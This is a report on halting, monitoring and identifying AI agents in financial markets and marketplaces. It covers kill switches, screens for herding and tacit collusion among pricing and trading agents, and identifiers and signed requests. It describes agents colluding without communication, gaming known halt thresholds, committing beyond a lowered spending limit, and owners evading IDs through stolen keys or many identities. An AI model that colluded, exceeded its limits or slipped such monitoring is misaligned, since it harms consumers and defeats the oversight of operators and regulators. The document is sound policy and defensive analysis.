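Pauses triggered by price bands can disrupt the links between prices, even when each pause follows the rule. On August 24, 2015, heavy selling at the opening led to nearly 1,300 pauses in about 470 securities, although the S&P 500 did not reach the 7% threshold that day. Most of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. With so many securities paused or slow to open, dealers struggled to value the baskets, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

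The evidence therefore supports short pauses after sudden moves more than long closures that everyone can anticipate. None of these cases involved large numbers of AI agents. Agents might sell ahead of a halt even faster than people do, because they can continuously calculate how close the market is to a published threshold.

### What could trigger a halt for AI agents

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research, alongside simulations of herding, in which many agents take the same action at about the same time.

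*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes more specific proposals for marketplaces where AI agents hire and pay one another, which may have no single price to watch. Triggers for a halt could include a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a shared resource, or the rate at which agents create new software tools. The marketplace would first charge particular agents more or limit how often they can act. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity until the anomaly had been classified and contained. Reid and colleagues suggest similar steps, with triggers such as how closely agents' actions correlate and how many customers' agents are switching between sellers.

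Neither paper proposes or tests a numerical threshold. High activity is a more ambiguous trigger than price, which works well for a stock exchange because everyone can see it and a crash is itself the harm that the halt should limit.

Suppose 100,000 households let agents choose their electricity supplier. One supplier cuts its price, and 40,000 agents switch to it within an hour. The surge is far above normal, but the agents are doing their job, and a halt would cost households money. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, and 35,000 of those agents leave in the next hour. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of loop, in which sellers' reactions set off further rounds of switching. Hourly switches fell by 5,000, but the number of agents that had switched twice rose from almost none to 35,000. A trigger that counted reversals would therefore distinguish the loop from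 the useful surge better than one that counted switches, but only if somebody could recognise the same agent at different suppliers.

False positives also do more harm when the response is automatic. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that AI overseers immediately freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction, and that only the hardest cases go to human experts. If every alert from the detector in the earlier calculation led to a freeze, about 50 innocent owners would lose the use of their agents for each harmful agent stopped. Quarantining a single suspicious payment would disrupt them less.

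### What a stopped agent leaves unfinished

A halt on a stock exchange leaves fairly little to clean up, because completed trades don't depend on one another and the exchange can hold or cancel the remaining orders. But many agents' tasks have steps that do depend on one another. An agent halted while moving a company's customer records might already have deleted half of the old copies before it finished checking the new ones.

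A trading agent can also be stopped after it has bought shares but before it has made the offsetting trade that limits its risk. A kill switch cancels orders but does not sell off what the participant already holds. When Knight stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning.

Agents also pass work to other agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that stopping a distributed task requires a reliable record of all the work an agent has started or delegated. They also call for a safe way to resume the task if the halt proves unjustified. Both are hard to provide when the other agents belong to different companies, which may have shipped goods before the halt.

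Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that spends several days negotiating to buy servers. During the talks, the owner lowers the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above $10,000. A kill switch would fail in the same way if the agent looked for a stop signal only when it began a task. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm their authority just before committing, and that marketplaces add a cooling-off period.

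Operators could also ask owners to mark points where an agent can safely stop, such as after it has checked a batch of copied records and before it deletes the originals. Operators could then let each agent reach its next safe point before pausing it, unless that agent was causing the harm.

### Whether to keep the thresholds secret

The thresholds for US trading halts are public, so investors know in advance when trading will stop, and an exchange cannot invent a reason to halt a share that its favoured customers are losing money on. For AI agents, by contrast, Reid and colleagues say trigger conditions must be hidden from participants so that their agents do not game them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues would also withhold monitoring details from all agents.

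As with spoofing rules, an owner could keep an agent just under a known threshold or split its activity among several agents. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder, but an owner with many cheap accounts can find it by experiment. In the model by Chen and colleagues, investors sell because they fear that trading will stop. Hiding the threshold would probably spread that selling over a wider range of prices without removing the fear.

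Secret thresholds have some precedent in finance. Traders know that the German trading system Xetra interrupts trading in a share when its price leaves a set range, but they are not told how wide the range is. Operators of agent marketplaces could likewise publish their rules and show the thresholds only to an independent auditor. Without such a check, an owner whose agent was halted could not tell whether the operator had followed its own rule.

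### Markets that nobody can halt alone

In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at a central bankers' forum, Adrian (2026) warned that fast automated trading may spread from busy exchanges to markets with fewer buyers and sellers. Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private markets and in markets where trading is split among many venues.

Limit Up-Limit Down shows how much coordination an effective halt needs. Data processors combine trades from all US exchanges into one reference price, and the listing exchange can call a pause that the other exchanges must obey. Many corporate bonds, by contrast, are traded privately between dealers and investors, and a dealer can stop only its own trading. Some of these bonds do not trade for days, so there may be no recent price to compare with a threshold.

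In the open environments described earlier, nobody can order all agents to stop. A marketplace can suspend agents on its own systems, but their activity may move to competitors that stay open, much as orders probably did when the New York Stock Exchange alone slowed trading in 2010. Similarly, an exchange can use a kill switch to cut off a faulty agent, but the agent can go on trading elsewhere unless other exchanges can recognise it.

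## Detecting herding and collusion among AI agents

An exchange can notice without statistics that 400 agents are selling the same share within ten minutes. A much weaker tendency to act alike is harder to detect because any two agents look unrelated, but it can still move a market when thousands of agents share it.

An operator can detect herding or tacit collusion only by comparing agents with one another. In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without an agreement.

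### How a small correlation adds up

Suppose each of *n* agents buys or sells some amount of a share each day. The amount averages zero and has variance *s*², so *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical trade. The average correlation between two agents is *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in lockstep. The variance of their combined trade is the sum of the *n* separate variances, plus a term *r*·*s*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ways to pair one agent with another:

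variance of the total = *n*·*s*² + *n*(*n* − 1)·*r*·*s*² = *n*·*s*²·(1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

If 1,000 agents trade independently, and each one's net buying has a standard deviation of *s*, most of their buying and selling cancels out and the total has a standard deviation of about 32*s*. If the correlation *r* between each pair of agents is 0.05, the variance of the total is 1 + 999*r*, or 50.95, times as large. The standard deviation grows by the square root of that, about 7.1, to 226*s*. The market then has to absorb swings about seven times as large, even though each agent trades as much as before.

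The multiple keeps growing with the number of agents:

| Agents | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 32 | 71 | 141 |

Robinhood's agent accounts, over 150,000 by September, would belong just below the bottom row if they all traded the same share.

No owner would notice a correlation of 0.05 between their agent's trades and another's, because one agent's trades would explain only a quarter of 1% of the variation in the other's. Two owners who compared their records would need about 1,600 trading days, more than six years, to be fairly sure the correlation was not chance.

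The exchange could detect the correlation within days. If the 1,000 agents were independent and their totals followed a bell curve, the daily total would exceed 95*s* in either direction about once in 370 days. With a correlation of 0.05, it would exceed that level on two days out of three. This test assumes that the exchange knows which orders come from agents. The total alone also cannot show why the agents trade alike.

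### Whether language models follow the crowd

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models in place of people. In the original, Cipriani and Guarino had 32 financial professionals trade an asset whose value could turn out to be high or low. Each professional received a private and possibly wrong clue about the value, and could see what earlier traders had done. Hansen and Lee gave four language models much the same instructions and averaged the results.

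The models used their private clues in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their clues because of other people's trades in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the trend.

That is reassuring only about herding that comes from imitation. Each trader in the experiment had their own clue, whereas a thousand agents that all read the same news story can sell together even if they ignore one another. Hansen and Lee treat similarity between models as a separate question and do not study it.

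The results also depended on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, as a financial firm probably would, the models began to follow other traders when doing so was profitable, though still not readily. Another version reversed the usual meaning of the colours, so that a red clue meant the asset was probably valuable and a green one meant it probably was not. In that version, the models made very few rational decisions. Since all four models date from early 2025 or before, the exact percentages matter less than how easily a change of wording shifted them.

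*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a fuller market, with an order book, dividends and agents that have different strategies and information. Language models told to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers stuck to those roles. Their trading produced some features of real markets, including bubbles and slow reactions to news. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could produce correlated trading because the models follow their instructions so consistently. A prompt that many traders copy from a forum could therefore be as great a herding risk as a model that many traders use.

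### Better models that agree more

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between models directly. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they worked out how strongly its trades responded to the price gap and subtracted that response from the trades. They then compared the remainders across all 21 pairs.

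The leftover trades were more alike when both models scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. An operator that tries to limit herding by counting how many agents use each company's models could therefore miss much of it.

Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance of the leftover trades below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That implies an average correlation of almost 0.5 between models. By the formula above, 1,000 agents with that correlation would produce swings about 22 times as large as 1,000 independent agents would.

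The real figure for individual agents is probably lower. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes much of the randomness that would make separate agents differ. They also subtracted only the response to the price gap, so a sensible shared reaction to an analyst's opinion counts as correlation. The 21 pairs come from only seven models and so aren't independent, which makes the link with ability less certain than its significance test suggests. None of the seven was among the strongest models of late 2026.

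Ross and colleagues then simulated a market over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. One language model controlled a share of the traders, and the rest traded at random. As the model's share rose, the price followed the true value more closely. When the model controlled every trader, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Similar behaviour helped here because the agents all estimated the value roughly correctly and traded towards it.

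In a second version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. This time the price error grew with the model's share, reaching five to seven times the error with random traders alone. With neutral comments, all of the orders from the three models tested had pushed the price in the right direction. With the new comments, only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did, compared with 54% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini model.

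This version was harsh because the comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told agents to trade on the lower estimate. It therefore partly tested whether models obey bad advice. Each simulated market also used a single model, so the experiment did not test whether agreement between different models does the same damage. But one false story reaching every agent is realistic enough, as the false tariff report of April 2025 showed.

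*Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They plan to compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, and to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated. The BIS also aims to test the agents under stress and try out interventions. In June 2026, the project was still under way, with a working prototype and a report planned, and the BIS had announced no results.

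### Pricing programs that punish a price cut

Economists have studied collusion between algorithms for longer. In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020) had simple reinforcement learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. With two programs, profits typically ended up 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

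To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and the two then raised their prices back to the old level over several rounds. This kind of response can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn $100 a day at a high price and $60 at the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other earns $130 for one day, a gain of $30. If the rival's response then reduces both sellers' earnings to $60 for even one day, the seller loses $40, which is more than it gained, so a program that has learned this has no reason to undercut.

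The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the real competitors might behave differently, so for some years there was good reason to think the result would not occur in real markets.

Language models weaken that argument because their training already covers a lot about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The researchers told them to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents also wrote plans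 between rounds, and the researchers' analysis of those plans suggested that avoiding price wars was one reason for the high prices.

Such plans are useful evidence, but a marketplace doesn't receive them.

### Collusion among traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends the study of algorithmic collusion to financial markets. Its simulated traders all have good information about an asset's value. If they compete, each trades heavily on that information, so the price quickly reflects it and little profit remains. They would earn more if they all traded cautiously. Reinforcement learning programs learned to do this in two different ways, without communicating.

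When there was little random trading in the market, the threat of retaliation kept the programs from trading heavily. A surprisingly large price move suggested that one of them had traded too heavily, and the others responded by trading heavily too, which cost everyone money. When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this to work. Instead, heavy trading sometimes produced a large loss by bad luck, and the programs then gave it up too soon and rarely tried it again. Because they all made this mistake, they all traded less heavily and made more money.

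In the second case there is no punishment, so a test for it would find nothing. Some of the pricing results may have the same cause. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices can come from programs that explore too little. Customers pay too much either way, but the remedy differs, because programs that explore too little could compete harder if they learned better.

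Dou and Goldstein have since studied investors who buy because prices are rising. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate such investors. Robinhood customers whose agents follow trends would be natural targets.

### The German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the competition authority. This gives researchers the kind of complete record that a platform operator has. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used price records to study pricing software that became widely available around 2017.

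The researchers did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for stations that suddenly changed how often they adjusted their prices, by how much, and how fast they responded to competitors. A station that changed abruptly in several of these ways had probably started using the software.

Stations that adopted pricing programs raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs taking time to learn about each other.

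A change such as new management might lead a station to adopt software and also raise its margins. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station. The comparison with isolated stations is even more helpful, because software that simply estimated demand better should have raised margins there too.

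The study infers who used software, without data on what the software did. Still, the 28% is hard to explain without some weakening of competition. Finding this effect required a legal duty to report every price and several years of data, both of which are unusual.

### Screens that a platform could run

A screen is a statistical test that picks out markets or groups of agents for closer examination. The simplest one looks for unusually stable prices, because colluding sellers have little reason to change a price that suits them all. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2006) studied sellers who had rigged bids to supply frozen perch to the US military. After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. The paper then looked for clusters of petrol stations with unusually steady prices around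 Louisville, Kentucky, and found none.

Prices can also be steady because costs are steady, or because sellers don't want to annoy regular customers. The screen also misses collusion when prices change. Software can reprice all day while keeping a comfortable margin above costs, so an operator would do better to measure how stable margins are, which requires knowing the sellers' costs.

A marketplace can also check whether one seller's price rises tend to follow another's. Suppose seller B raises its price in 5% of all hours, but in 60% of the hours that follow a rise by seller A. That is far too often for coincidence, but the two may buy from the same wholesaler. A higher wholesale price would then produce this pattern if A's agent checks its costs more often than B's. The operator learns more from looking at how B responds when A raises its price for a reason that affects A alone, such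 as a higher delivery charge from its courier. B has no cost reason to follow those rises, although it might still decide that it can now charge more.

For herding, an exchange can search the agents' orders for a pattern of buying and selling that many of them share. It records each agent's net purchases in, say, 1,000 short intervals. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then finds the single pattern that explains the most variation. Among 1,000 unrelated agents, chance would produce a pattern that explains about four agents' worth of variation. If the average correlation is 0.05 and spread evenly, the pattern explains about 51 agents' worth, which is the value of the bracket in the formula above. The exchange can also see which agents follow the pattern most closely.

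Agents' orders can have a strong shared component without harming anybody. Many owners may tell their agents to invest part of their salary on payday, for example, and real news also makes agents trade alike. The exchange can first subtract the effects of paydays, market-wide moves and announcements, but it has to choose what to subtract. If it subtracts too little, it will mistake harmless trading for herding, and if it subtracts the reaction to a news story that turns out to be false, it will remove the herding it was trying to detect.

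All three screens passively observe the agents. An operator can learn more by changing the conditions and watching the reaction, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a price cut. Suppose two sellers on a marketplace, A and B, both charge $100 for the same headphones. The marketplace pays for a coupon that cuts A's price to $90 for one day. If B matches the $90 and goes back to $100 when the coupon expires, B is acting like an ordinary competitor. If B drops to $70 and takes a week to climb back, that resembles the punishment in the experiment. But B's agent might have mistaken the coupon for the start of a clearance sale and hurried to sell its own stock first, so the marketplace would have to repeat the test with different products and at different times.

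It could also stop showing sellers each other's prices for a few days. If prices then fall, sellers' reactions to each other were probably keeping them high, though sellers who can't see competitors' prices may also cut their own to be safe.

Stock exchanges have less freedom to experiment. An exchange that placed fake orders to see how agents reacted would be misleading traders much as a spoofer does, and delaying prices for only some customers would be unfair to them. It could instead ask firms to run copies of their agents in a simulated market, as Ross and colleagues did with models, but an agent might behave differently if it can tell that the market is not real.

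### Whether a pattern is enough to act on

Competition law mostly doesn't prohibit what the pricing programs in these experiments do. In the United States and the European Union, companies can generally watch each other's public prices and respond to them. Enforcers need evidence of an agreement or some other coordination between the companies, and the programs leave none.

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes making it illegal for a company to use a pricing program that rewards competitors for high prices and punishes them for low ones, whether or not anyone had agreed to it. Investigators could test the program directly, which they can't do with a human manager's mind.

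*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes relying more on the data. Its audit estimates how much more a seller could have earned by pricing differently, given what its competitors charged. The estimate is small for a seller that is really competing, but a colluding seller fails the audit because it could have earned more right away by undercutting its competitors. A badly designed pricing program can also fail, but that doesn't matter much under this approach because sellers would have to use programs that can pass.

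Others doubt that the problem justifies new rules. Schwalbe (2018) argued in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* that collusion without communication would be much harder for algorithms than many lawyers assumed. The later petrol and language model studies weaken that position, but they cover few sellers in simple markets. False positives are now a stronger objection. A marketplace that screens a million products would flag many honest sellers, for the same reason that most spoofing alerts can be wrong.

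A platform that restricted herding agents merely for acting alike would also sometimes punish them for being right. Hansen and Lee give the example of customers withdrawing money from a bank that really is insolvent. When agents agree because they have all understood the news correctly, they make prices more accurate, as in the first simulation by Ross and colleagues. Ross and colleagues call for regular audits of correlation across whole populations of models, but do not propose penalties for it.

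Much of this disagreement goes away if the response is in proportion to the evidence. A strong pattern justifies asking owners for their agents' instructions and logs, running a coupon test or slowing trading for a minute, because these steps do little harm if the operator is wrong. A fine or a ban should require more evidence, such as instructions to punish undercutting, or an owner who keeps a program running after learning what it does. Halts triggered by correlation, which Reid and colleagues suggested, fall in between, because they need no proof of wrongdoing but also stop innocent agents.

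British regulators have warned about collusion among AI agents for some time but have not settled on a standard of proof. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in May 2024 that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection. Hall added that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025, he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said that if the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

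By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee met a week after that report and concluded that agents could destabilise markets even when each one acts as its owner intended (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). If many agents respond alike to the same information or incentives, they could move deposits and investments faster and leave firms and authorities less time to react. Hall sits on the committee, so the two assessments are not independent.

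The committee also judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. A survey the Bank and the FCA published in October supports that. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions and 22% had some with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

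The committee said that safeguards had to keep pace and that someone would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate. It made no formal recommendation on agents and set no threshold for action. It was more definite about traceability, which it defined as knowing which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. An exchange needs at least some of this information to run any of these tests on AI agents, because otherwise it cannot tell their orders from everyone else's.

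## Identifying the agent behind an action

### Algorithm labels in Europe and India

EU regulators have received labels for trading algorithms since January 2018. An investment firm has to report each transaction to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. Field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for carrying it out. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) describes an investment decision algorithm as one that determines which financial instrument to buy or sell. After that decision, an execution algorithm works out how to place the orders. If a bank's portfolio manager decides to buy a million shares and a program spreads the purchase over the day, the report identifies the manager in field 57 and the program in field 59.

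The firm creates the algorithm's label itself. The UK version of the rule, in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires a separate label for each set of code or trading strategy. The firm must use the label consistently and never give it to another algorithm. EU exchanges also keep both labels with every order, including cancelled ones, so a regulator investigating spoofing can ask for them.

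The rule has no minimum size or speed. But field 57 applies only when the firm trades for itself or manages money for a client who has left the decisions to it. If a customer's own agent tells a broker to buy a share, the broker has not made the decision, so it does not name the agent. The labels also do little to help detect herding, because two banks that run the same vendor's program will label it differently.

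The EU is simplifying its reporting rules but keeping these labels for now. In July, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) listed optional fields that regulators should stop prioritising, such as the one that marks short sales, but neither algorithm field is on the list. ESMA also wants a single reporting system, which could start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*. ESMA has not yet chosen the system's fields.

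India's markets regulator, SEBI, covers small investors directly in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular on orders that software sends through a broker's programming interface (API). Each order must carry an identifier from the exchange. The broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and for any change to it. If an algorithm goes wrong, the exchange can use a kill switch on all orders that carry the algorithm's identifier.

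Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms send more than 10 orders per second to any one exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. Orders from slower algorithms still carry a standard tag that marks them as algorithmic, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). The exchange's systems reject orders with certain invalid tags.

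This threshold works better for fast trading programs than for AI agents. An investor could send 225,000 orders over a trading day of six and a quarter hours without exceeding it, and an agent that takes a few seconds over each trade would stay far below it. If the 400 sellers in the earlier example had built their own agents in India, none of them would have had to register. Their shared tag would show only that software had sent the orders. The exchange would learn more if they had all used one commercial product, because algorithm providers have to register everything they offer, and each algorithm has the same identifier across brokers.

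SEBI has a further rule for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see. The provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm and re-register it whenever its logic changes. An agent built on a large language model seems to qualify as a black box. The circular does not address whether a new version of the model counts as a change of logic.

SEBI planned to start applying the rules in August 2025 but postponed them to October after brokers and vendors asked for more time. Most brokers were still not ready, so SEBI (2025) set a series of deadlines and threatened to bar brokers that missed them from taking on new API trading customers. The rules have applied to every broker since April 1, 2026.

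Enforcement is now the harder part. Commercial algorithms have to run on the broker's servers, but investors who write their own can run them at home from a fixed internet address. In November, the exchange warned brokers and algorithm providers not to pass ordinary investors off as "tech-savvy" to get them this access, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). Brokers must obtain a declaration from each customer with this access or face a penalty of ₹5,000 per customer. The total penalty is capped at ₹100,000 (roughly $1,000), so it stops rising after 20 missing declarations. SEBI also plans to issue guidelines on AI soon, with rules on disclosure and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026).

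### Model, instance, owner or chain

The European and Indian labels identify a firm's program or a registered strategy. That is often too coarse for AI agents, because two owners can give the same software opposite instructions.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents attach an identifier to their more significant actions, such as purchases. The identifier could come with an "agent card" that describes the underlying AI system, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. A bank might see more of the card than another agent would. The paper also proposes combining identifiers with real-time monitoring and logs of what the agent did.

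*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the identifier in more detail. Each ID refers to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system, so two customers talking to the same model are using two instances. The ID contains a unique string and can link to safety documents, past incidents, the instance that started this one and any instances this one has started.

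*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added two things that an agent's ID could carry. Identity binding ties the agent to a legal entity, such as a person or company. In certification, somebody vouches for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use. The legal identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when needed, for example in a legal dispute.

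The differences matter most when agents delegate. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to buy 500 lamps. The agent starts three others: one collects prices, one emails suppliers and one places the order. The price collector gets stuck in a loop and sends 50,000 requests to a supplier's website in an hour. The supplier's options depend on what the requests identify:

| What the requests identify | What the supplier can block | Drawback |
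|---|---|---|
| The model | Every agent that uses the model | Other customers' agents lose access |
| The instance | The price collector | The main agent can start a replacement with a new ID |
| The owner | All four of the shop's agents | The supplier loses the order for 500 lamps |
| The chain from price collector to main agent to owner | The price collector and its replacements | Every agent has to pass on the links |

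A chain also lets the supplier set one limit for the main agent and everything it starts. If each instance had its own limit of 1,000 requests an hour, an agent could get another 50,000 by starting 50 sub-agents.

But the links break easily. The shop's agent might start its price collector through a different model provider, which can't know about the main agent unless someone passes on its ID. A user can also avoid a link by copying the contents of one session into a new one. Chan and colleagues suggest that a provider could look for similar inputs across a customer's sessions, but they consider this invasive and would reserve it for high-stakes uses.

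### How a website checks a signed request

An agent can easily give a false identity. Web requests include a line of text that names the software sending them, and anyone can copy another program's name into that line. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but they change, and many users can share one.

Web Bot Auth, a design under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses digital signatures instead. The IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards, and it set up a working group on the subject in 2025. If the lamp buyer's agents run on a provider's servers, a signed request works like this:

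1. The provider creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website, say agents.example.
2. When the price collector requests a page from lamps.example, the provider's software writes a short text. This contains the name of the site it is contacting, the address of the key directory, the time and an expiry time. The software computes signature = Sign(private key, text) and attaches the signature to the request, along with a list of the parts it signed.
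3. The supplier's website rebuilds the text from the request it received and fetches the public key from the directory. It then computes Verify(public key, text, signature), which returns either "valid" or "invalid". If anyone has changed a signed part, the result is "invalid". The website also rejects a signature that has expired.
4. If the signature is valid, the website knows that the request came from somebody who holds the private key of agents.example. It then applies its own rules to decide whether to admit the request, slow it down or refuse it.

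Someone who intercepts the request can't reuse its signature on a bank's website, because the signed text includes lamps.example. They might be able to reuse it for another page on lamps.example before it expires. The provider can prevent that by signing the page's full address, and the website can reject any signature it has already received.

*IDs for AI Systems* lists the attacks an ID has to withstand. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Signatures protect well against alteration and forgery. Whether they prevent the third attack depends on who holds the private key. A provider that runs the agent can keep the key on its own servers, but an owner who runs an agent on a laptop can share the key with any other program.

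Large companies have led adoption. In July 2025, OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent this way. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began verifying these signatures that summer, and Amazon's cloud business added support later in the year. A small shop that uses Cloudflare or Amazon's cloud can therefore recognise signed agents without writing any code.

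A signature from OpenAI shows the shop that the request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer was using it. In the table's terms, this is closer to identifying the model than the instance or the owner. If one customer's agent misbehaves, the shop can either block the agent for all customers or send OpenAI the time and details of the request and hope that OpenAI acts.

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper for a project on how organisations can identify AI agents, control what they may do and record what they did. It invited comments until April. It also started a broader initiative on standards for AI agents in February. The concept paper was mainly about agents that companies run on their own systems. This is an easier problem than the one a public website or marketplace faces, because a company can refuse to run an agent that has no ID.

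### Whether identifiers make agents accountable

The best argument for identifiers is that they let people connect an agent's actions and then stop it. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a product-recommendation agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block the agent, but it can move on to others. If the forums all report the same ID, the company running the agent receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down.

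In another scenario, an agent starts sub-agents that make scam phone calls, and the police use the sub-agents' IDs to find the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could instead trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. Somebody also has to act on the information. The CME could link all of Sarao's orders to him, yet he went on manipulating prices for years.

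An ID doesn't show that an agent behaves well, and a certificate attached to the ID may be weak evidence of good behavior. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that the certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Dishonest websites had more to gain from a certificate that made them look honest.

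An agent's private key can also be stolen. The thief can then act in the agent's name, and the agent's owner may have to explain purchases or attacks that somebody else made. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. The provider can revoke a stolen key by removing it from the directory, but only after noticing the theft. Even then, websites that have saved a copy of the key may keep accepting it for a while.

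An owner can also create many identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues give the example of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Every account had an identifier. Whether bans deter this kind of fraud depends mainly on what a new identity costs. If a fraudster can make $10 with each identity before losing it, and a new one costs $1, the profit from *n* identities is:

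*n* × ($10 − $1) = $9*n*

Faster detection might cut the $10 to $5, but the fraud would still be profitable. A refundable $20 deposit would make it unprofitable if the fraudster lost the deposit when the platform banned the identity. A check that limits each person to one identity would also make it unprofitable, provided that criminals can't cheaply buy other people's identities. But a deposit burdens honest owners who have little money.

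The agents that most need watching may have no identifier. An investor in India could have an agent click through a broker's website instead of using the API, and the agent's orders might then look like a person's. Somebody who runs an open model on their own computer has no provider to issue the agent an ID.

A platform could treat a missing ID as suspicious, but this is weak evidence. Take the earlier population of 1,000,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful. If 90% of the honest agents carry IDs but only 20% of the harmful ones do, the agents without IDs are:

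- Honest: 999,900 × 10% = 99,990
- Harmful: 100 × 80% = 80

An agent without an ID is about eight times as likely to be harmful as the average agent, but more than 99.9% of agents without IDs are honest, so blocking them all would be excessive. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit these agents, perhaps with a limit on how often they can make requests.

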